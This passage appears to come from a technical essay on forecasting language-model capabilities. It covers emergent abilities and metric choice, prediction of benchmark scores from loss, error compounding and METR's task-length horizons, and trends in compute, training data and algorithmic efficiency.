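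"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives examples from several model families. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, but some with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers had suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without changing either in the way they suggested.

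Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Arithmetic benchmarks usually give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 59%. Tasks with many steps behave similarly. When the team gave credit for partly correct answers, Quanta Magazine reported, the models' addition improved gradually as they grew.

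Wei and his co-authors anticipated part of this argument. On six of the tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling while the scores were still near chance. But they considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on many classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a category and there is no partial credit for the scoring to leave out. They also couldn't tell from the falling loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

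Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge to the metric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and repeatedly tested them on 12 benchmarks during training. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), all three models scored no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

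Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics, and the turning point remained. They used the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the turning point, but this is weak evidence of knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned any answers.

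Both sides can be right about their own measurements. A model may make the correct answer more probable just by learning to write plausible answers, which lowers its loss without helping it tell the correct answer from the others. Wei's team saw that kind of early improvement, while Du and colleagues used metrics that depend on the model telling the options apart. The choice of metric explains the jumps in arithmetic well, but that doesn't show that every ability grows gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

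The format of a question can sometimes make an ability look sudden. Bhagia and colleagues made their predictions by checking to which full answer a model assigned the highest probability. When they instead listed the options in the prompt and asked for a letter, small models scored at chance. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for about 70,000 training steps and the 13-billion one for about 20,000, and then each improved rapidly on every benchmark at once. The simultaneous rise suggests that the models were learning to answer by letter rather than suddenly acquiring knowledge of eight subjects. No sigmoid fitted the whole curve. The team could predict the final MMLU score to within half a point, but only by using data from the first quarter to half of the large models' own training.

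For forecasting, the cause of a jump matters less than whether small models' scores can predict it. If all the small models score at chance, their scores don't show when the rise will begin. A finer metric may show this for arithmetic, but a threshold like the one at 2.2 can be found only by training a model that crosses it. The 2.2 figure also applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.

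### Probability that moves among the wrong answers

Schaeffer returned to the problem with a larger team to find out why multiple-choice scores are so much harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the wrong answers. An invented question with four options shows how this works:

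| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of one tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct answer (nats) | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 36% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The probabilities don't add up to one because a model can also continue the text in ways that aren't among the options. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower. But it has also learned that people are likely to write the tempting answer, and it now gets the question wrong because it gives that answer a higher probability than the correct one.

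Schaeffer and his co-authors calculated how closely performance on each question followed training compute, across five open model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, but scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

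This finding means that a continuous metric isn't enough to make scores predictable. A Brier score, for example, is continuous but still depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. However, the correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of them. Much of the variation on individual questions can cancel out, which is consistent with Bhagia's prediction errors of less than a point on MMLU.

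One remedy is to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Schaeffer's team thought this might work, because the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to change together as compute grows. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simple version, using a loss that compares the correct answer with the alternatives. It made the second stage more accurate, reducing the average relative error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But it made the first stage less accurate, and the combined error on MMLU rose from less than 1 point to 9 or 10. The new loss varied too little to be a good intermediate step. On PIQA, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.65 nats as accuracy rose from chance to 83%.

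### How often the relationship holds

Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method works, so individual successes don't show how common predictable scores are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much, or showed no trend.

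The 39% figure depends partly on what counts as a failure. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted sudden S-shaped improvements as failures because they are hard to extrapolate, although a sigmoid can describe them afterward. The earlier study had also claimed predictability mainly for averages over many tasks. So 39% isn't the probability that a forecast for another benchmark will succeed, but it does show that forecasters can't assume a clean trend without checking for one.

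They also found that changing the validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, could reverse a comparison even though the models and their benchmark scores stayed the same. The earlier study had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text. But the C4 models did better when the team compared models with the same loss on computer code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with one validation text and clearly different curves with the other.

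Results also differed between research groups. A second study used ten of the same tasks and some of the same training text, and three of the tasks showed clearly different trends. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but improved steadily in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first study, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some apparent failures therefore result from too little data. The reversals on CoQA are more serious because fitting a better curve cannot remove them.

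### Alternatives to the average loss

Several newer methods bypass the average loss or replace it with something more informative. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. The formula resembles a scaling law for loss but has no floor, because they assume a perfect model would answer every question correctly. They also offer a variant with a lower ceiling, since some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabeled questions. The formula produces an S-shaped curve without a separate sigmoid.

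The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-stage method with a sigmoid. The team attributes the difference to the second stage magnifying errors from the first.

Bhagia's team had found direct prediction less reliable, but the two results are less contradictory than they look. Bhagia's direct formula had seven adjustable constants fitted to only 16 finished runs. Apple's has two constants, and its main experiments kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20. Apple also extrapolated over a much shorter distance and excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit. Its method seems better for predicting the next run in a series with an unchanged recipe.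 The evidence favors the two-stage method for a target a hundred times larger or a model trained on far more tokens per parameter.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores. It takes a model's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual pieces of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of training. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points over 66 tasks. A sigmoid based on average loss was off by 3.6 points, even though it used the true future loss instead of a prediction.

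One comparison suggests that the average probability may contribute little. On 8 of 10 standard benchmarks, the network was more accurate when given only past scores than when also given the average probability. Averaging hides which tokens improved, and those may be the ones that matter for a particular task. The sigmoid did worst on new model families, where its error was about four times as large as on familiar ones. But all these forecasts covered the remainder of a single training run, which is easier to predict than the performance of a model that nobody has started to train.

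Average loss is also a poor way to rank finished models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The models' ranking by loss on web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by benchmark score, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had the models predict the text of worked solutions, token by token, and combined 80 statistics from these predictions, such as how often the next token was among a model's top five guesses. The correlation rose to 0.81 on benchmarks they had not used to choose the combination.

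Better text alone was not enough, since an existing method that measured a weighted loss on worked solutions reached only 0.33. Loss worked poorly here partly because the models had also gone through different post-training, whose benefits loss largely does not reflect. In a separate test on models still in training, statistics from worked solutions roughly halved the error of forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute.

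Outsiders often don't know a model's pretraining loss. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) therefore uses models' results on standard benchmarks to predict their performance on other tasks, across many model families. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score developers can realistically expect after post-training, given the compute they used for pretraining. This estimate suits forecasts of the best available model, because that model has usually had careful post-training.

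### When equal loss means equal ability

The evidence that loss predicts benchmark scores is strongest for models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored nearly the same, whether they had reached that loss with more parameters or more tokens. The rank correlation between loss and score was about 0.95 or stronger on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. Another 28 models, trained from scratch with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, fell largely on the same curves. Published results for Meta's first LLaMA models mostly agreed, except that early in training the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss.

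Du and colleagues also kept the tokenizer and architecture fixed, but these may matter less than the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite later work in which models with equal loss had equal ability despite different architectures, training settings and even tokenizers, as long as they were trained on the same text. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and use it to choose between model designs from small experiments, but they don't extend it to comparisons between training datasets.

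An example shows why the data matter. Suppose the validation text is half news and half mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.0 on the news and 1.0 on the mathematics, and another, trained on more mathematics, has 2.2 and 0.8. Both average 1.5 nats, but the second gives the correct mathematical tokens about 22% more probability and will probably do better on a mathematics test. If the validation text were all news, the second model would appear weaker.

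Equal loss is therefore good evidence of equal ability for base models trained on the same data and tested on the same text. It is much weaker evidence for models from different companies, or for two generations from one company if the training data changed. A developer who adds a lot of mathematics or code to the training mix needs to refit the curve from loss to accuracy before using it for another forecast.

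## From error rates to the length of tasks

A benchmark question usually needs one answer, but most paid work takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes, so task length can grow exponentially even while progress per step slows. The arithmetic is sound, but when combined with the scaling laws for loss, it explains only a small part of the measured growth.

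### How errors compound

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length H at which the model succeeds half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −ε, so H is about 0.693/ε. Halving the error rate doubles the length:

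| Accuracy per step | Gain from the row above (points) | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | | 34 |
| 99% | 1 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 |
| 99.875% | 0.125 | 554 |

A chart of the first column would show progress slowing to a stop, while a chart of the last column would show steady doubling. The effect occurs only when accuracy is already high. Raising p from 50% to 60% lengthens the task only from 1 step to 1.4.

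The length of task a model can complete also depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete 69 steps with 50% probability, 22 with 80% probability, and only one with 99% probability.

Now suppose that the error rate falls as a power of compute, ε = k × C^(−q). Then

H ≈ (0.693 / k) × C^q

so the length of tasks rises as a power of compute. If compute grows by a factor g every year, the length grows by a factor g^q every year, which is exponential growth. The exponent q determines how fast it is.

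### A task where only the length is hard

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived the same formula for H and then measured how long a task real models can complete. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

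The first test used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best one, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas at a constant accuracy of 99% this would have taken 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though four sizes per family were too few to establish a scaling law.

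The models fell short of the formula because their errors weren't independent. Accuracy dropped as the task went on, and Sinha and his co-authors looked for the cause by replacing the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varying how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect the team calls self-conditioning, and it appeared in larger models too. One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more of them. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

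A second test gave each model many words in a single turn and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models would score almost the same on a test of single additions, even though GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long.

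Adding up a list is a narrow kind of long task. A short program could do it, several helpers could share it, and the scoring gave no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their test necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### How METR measures task length

The steps in real work are harder to count exactly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates where it has no reliable human times. METR researcher David Rein gave examples in an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*.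 Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled components takes about eight hours.

METR runs each AI model six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success declines, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of work for a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than someone who knows the code. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

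Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Rein's interviewer pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might both take a couple of minutes for people who know how. Rein replied that METR tries to leave expertise out. He hopes to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which is also the input to the compounding formula.

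### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In 2025, Toby Ord proposed applying the formula directly to METR's data. If an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

The time horizon h is then a half-life. A model with a horizon of two hours would complete 39-minute tasks with 80% probability but reach 99% only on tasks shorter than two minutes. This constant-hazard model has one adjustable number per AI model, one fewer than METR's curve, and still fits the original data reasonably well.

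Several findings count against taking the constant-hazard model literally. A Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task, fits almost as well, and its estimated hazard falls as the task goes on for nearly every AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. It found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, a model that completes 95% of two-minute tasks should complete only 46% of 30-minute ones.

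GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt carried the same independent risk of failure, six successes in a row would occur on at most 7% of these tasks and six failures in a row on at most 5%.

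The formula can still work if the hazard describes the tasks instead of the attempts. Suppose that 2% of the subtasks in some field are beyond a model. A task with 34 subtasks then has a 50% chance of containing none of them, and the model will fail every time on tasks that do contain one. GPT-5's results look like a mixture of such fixed gaps and bad luck. Retrying helps only with the bad luck, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a few more attempts will complete the task.

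Comparing a model's 50% and 80% horizons is an imperfect test of Ord's curve. METR (2026) cautions that its two horizons aren't fully independent estimates, because the same two-parameter curve produces both. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon by making the fitted curve less steep.

### How fast time horizons are growing

METR originally estimated, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, that horizons double about every seven months. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and starting the trend in 2024 gave 89 days (METR, 2026).

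The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of them, in which the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of those tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

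| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old test had few tasks that long, and by May METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more when a model solves nearly every task. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier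 models changed less.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies the treatment of the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length could still change the slope, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

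Fithian's flat stretch is an error of this kind. It makes the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Some of the growth up to about 2024 may therefore have required little improvement in the models. The flat stretch can't explain the rise from two hours in September 2025 to a working week in late 2026, because that rise is entirely above it.

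*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to METR's data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

The horizon also depends on which tasks are measured. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). A company's everyday requests may include some that nobody could complete, which would shorten its horizon at high reliability. But Naam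 also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, so the doubling time may not apply to ordinary work either.

### Checking the growth against the loss

The simplest way to test the whole chain from compute to task length numerically is to assume that the error rate per step is proportional to the reducible loss. The quantization model gives a reason to expect this, since the excess loss there is proportional to the share of predictions that need a missing skill. If the steps of a task drew on skills in the same proportions as ordinary text, the share of steps that a model couldn't do would shrink at the same rate as the excess loss.

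If compute grows fivefold a year, the exponents from the two fits of the Chinchilla law imply that task length grows by a factor of

5^0.155 = 1.28 to 5^0.178 = 1.33

a year. METR's estimates are 3.3 to 10 times a year. Over five years, the loss would lengthen tasks about fourfold, while doubling every seven months would lengthen them 380-fold.

The gap remains even after accounting for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold and task length 1.6-fold. With Besiroglu's exponent, effective compute would have to grow 800-fold a year for task length to grow even 3.3-fold. To close the gap, errors would have to fall by 70% to 90% in a year in which the reducible loss falls by about a quarter.

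So at least one assumption must be wrong. Errors may fall much faster than the loss, as they do on the upper part of the S-curve that converts loss to accuracy. On the invented test in the previous section, each further reduction of 0.1 nats eventually cuts the error rate to about a quarter of what it was. Suppose the steps of a task follow that curve and the reducible loss starts at 0.30 nats. With Hoffmann's constants, task length would grow by a factor of 2.5 in the first year, which is close to the slowest of METR's estimates. But the loss falls by less each year, so the growth factor would drop to 2.0 in the second year and 1.7 in the third, whereas METR's estimates of the growth rate have risen. A steep curve could therefore explain much of the growth, but explaining its acceleration would take faster-growing inputs or some other change.

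Agents may also be getting better at recovering from their mistakes. If a model errs on 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors, 0.5% of steps are fatal and it lasts for 138 steps. If it learns to repair 90%, it lasts for 693 steps, five times as many, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate. Agents can often repair their errors in software work, because they can run their code and see when it fails.

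The remaining possibility is that much of the growth comes from outside pretraining. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning, so the two have the same pretraining loss and a chart of that loss would show no difference between them. In the word-adding test, V3 couldn't manage even four steps in a turn when it had to answer immediately, while R1 managed more than 100. Part of that difference comes from letting R1 write out its work, and Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models also lasted longer when they could do so.

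These explanations can all be true, and task results alone can't easily separate them, since a model that reasons at length also has more chances to catch its errors. Forecasters therefore can't convert loss into a time horizon with the compounding formula alone and have to fit the conversion to past models. That fit also includes whatever error recovery and post-training contributed over the same years, so it will hold only as long as they keep improving in step with the loss.

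## How fast the inputs grow, counting better algorithms and data

Task lengths have grown much faster than the falling loss alone would predict, and faster-growing inputs could explain part of the gap. The earlier examples assumed that compute grows fivefold a year, which is the average for the largest language models since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Better algorithms and training text add to that growth, but researchers disagree about how much, and some of the gains appear only at large scale.

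| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Size of language datasets | 3.7 times |

Epoch AI estimates a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the first figure. Compute has grown faster than cost because chips have improved in performance per dollar. Spending 3.5 times as much money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute.

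### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. In an average year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors give annual growth of 3.6 times, somewhat below the 4.2 times that Epoch measured directly, because data on one or more factors are missing for many models. On a logarithmic scale, additional chips contributed about 40% of the growth, longer runs a third, and faster chips the rest.

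Training runs can't keep getting longer. A company that wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of e^g a year, and that a run keeps the ones it started with. The effective compute of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch expects the longest runs to reach roughly this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Their length has recently grown by about 1.4 times a year, so without that contribution, growth in compute would drop from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

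Growth may already have slowed. The largest run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the following summer. Companies rarely publish their compute, so such a run may exist without outsiders knowing. But Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress* said in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

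### Limits on chips, electricity and money

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips doubles every year, which can't last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading companies have sustained this growth so far by starting with a small share of the world's AI chips and taking a larger share each year. Once they have most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production, and the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

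Anthropic's spending on compute is still rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending also pays for serving customers and running experiments, so it doesn't translate directly into larger training runs.

Electricity limits how many chips a developer can run in one place. An Amazon data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, computing capacity equivalent to 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a capital cost of $35 billion. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so plans for 2028 are already fairly visible. The largest known site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028,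 which is growth of about 2.2 times a year. Larger sites alone won't produce a fivefold increase, though developers can also train across several sites or run them more efficiently.

Epoch nevertheless thinks that current trends can continue through 2030. A forecaster should probably also consider slower growth, since chip sales and the size of the largest sites are growing much more slowly than training compute. With Besiroglu's exponent, growth of 2.5 times a year removes 15% of the reducible loss annually, compared with 25% for growth of five times a year.

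### Parameters and the supply of text

Parameter counts are the least documented input, because most leading companies keep them secret. If compute grows 5-fold a year and text 3.7-fold, C ≈ 6ND implies that the number of parameters in use grows only about 1.35-fold. This estimate is crude because the two rates come from different groups of models, but it fits an outsider's claim, made in a discussion of *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, that no model both notably larger than GPT-4 and fully modern in its methods appeared until late 2025.

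Developers have been using compute to train on more text rather than to train larger models. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 38 billion parameters in use per token and 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, which matters more to a company with many customers than a slightly lower loss.

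Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, from April 2025, used about 30 trillion tokens. If datasets grew 3.7 times a year from there, they would grow tenfold in 1.8 years and reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2027. Developers could then use lower-quality text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. They could also generate text with other models or train on the same text repeatedly.

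### Training on repeated text

Repetition changes the scaling law as well as its constants. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues described earlier, a shortage of text hurt large models more than small ones, contrary to the Chinchilla law. They propose a different formula, where U is the number of unique tokens and the developer repeats them as often as helps:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

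With unlimited text, the reducible loss falls as N^−α, and with an unlimited model it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)). Both exponents come from the quantization model, on which Xu's team based the formula. When both text and model size are limited, the constant ρ controls how they combine. If ρ is large, the scarcer input determines almost all of the reducible loss, and adding more of the other barely helps. The formula has the same shape as the Meta team's law with the extra exponent k, but has one fewer constant to fit.

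Xu and colleagues fitted it to models trained on 100, 200 and 300 million unique tokens and predicted the losses on 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. For an infinitely large model, the fitted formula reduces to

L = 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125)

with U in billions of tokens. On 100 million tokens, the limit is 3.31. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters had already reached 3.35, so no increase in size could have lowered the loss by more than about 0.04 nats. Four times as much text would lower the limit by 0.48.

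The formula shouldn't be extrapolated to commercial scale. The largest experiment used 400 million tokens, and at 10 trillion the formula gives a loss of 1.02, far below the floors in both Chinchilla fits. But even at commercial scale, a forecast based on total compute will probably be too optimistic once text is the bottleneck.

Extra compute can replace a little of the missing text. Xu's team had models predict each passage twice, once as written and once with some of the preceding tokens hidden at random, which discourages memorization. With 200 to 400 million unique tokens, this worked about as well as having 1.3 times as much text. That is useful, but at recent growth rates it would postpone a shortage by only about two and a half months.

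### How researchers estimate effective compute

Suppose a new training method reaches some loss with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the old method would have needed 3 × 10²⁴. The new method has an efficiency gain of 3, and its effective compute, relative to the old method, is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster can then put effective compute into the old method's scaling law to predict the loss.

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how fast this gain grows. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one from newspapers. About 231 models came with enough information to use. The team fitted the version of the Chinchilla law given earlier, in which progress shrinks the parameter term at rate p and the data term at rate q. Parameter efficiency then doubles every (α/p) × ln 2 years and data efficiency every (β/q) × ln 2 years. Because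 compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, the doubling times combine as

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If each kind of efficiency doubles every 16 months, for example, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues also found that the gain doubled roughly every eight months, or grew 2.8 times a year. The 90% confidence interval was about 2 to 22 months, or 64 to 1.5 times a year. Over nine years, the central estimate compounds to a gain of 22,000 times, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warned that none of their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000 times. The 22,000 figure comes from compounding a yearly rate, on the assumption that a method's gain is the same at every scale.

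### Why later estimates disagree

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a problem with all estimates based on published models, which is that companies don't choose their inputs at random. Companies with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, in which case the analysis confuses the two causes. Or a company with better algorithms may decide it needs less data, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

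MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found much faster progress. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the least compute needed to reach a given score on a set of tests fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This figure includes post-training, and it describes catching up to a level that someone has already reached, which can be much easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. This counts as a huge gain in efficiency if the teacher's compute is left out, but it doesn't help developers build a better teacher.

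Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

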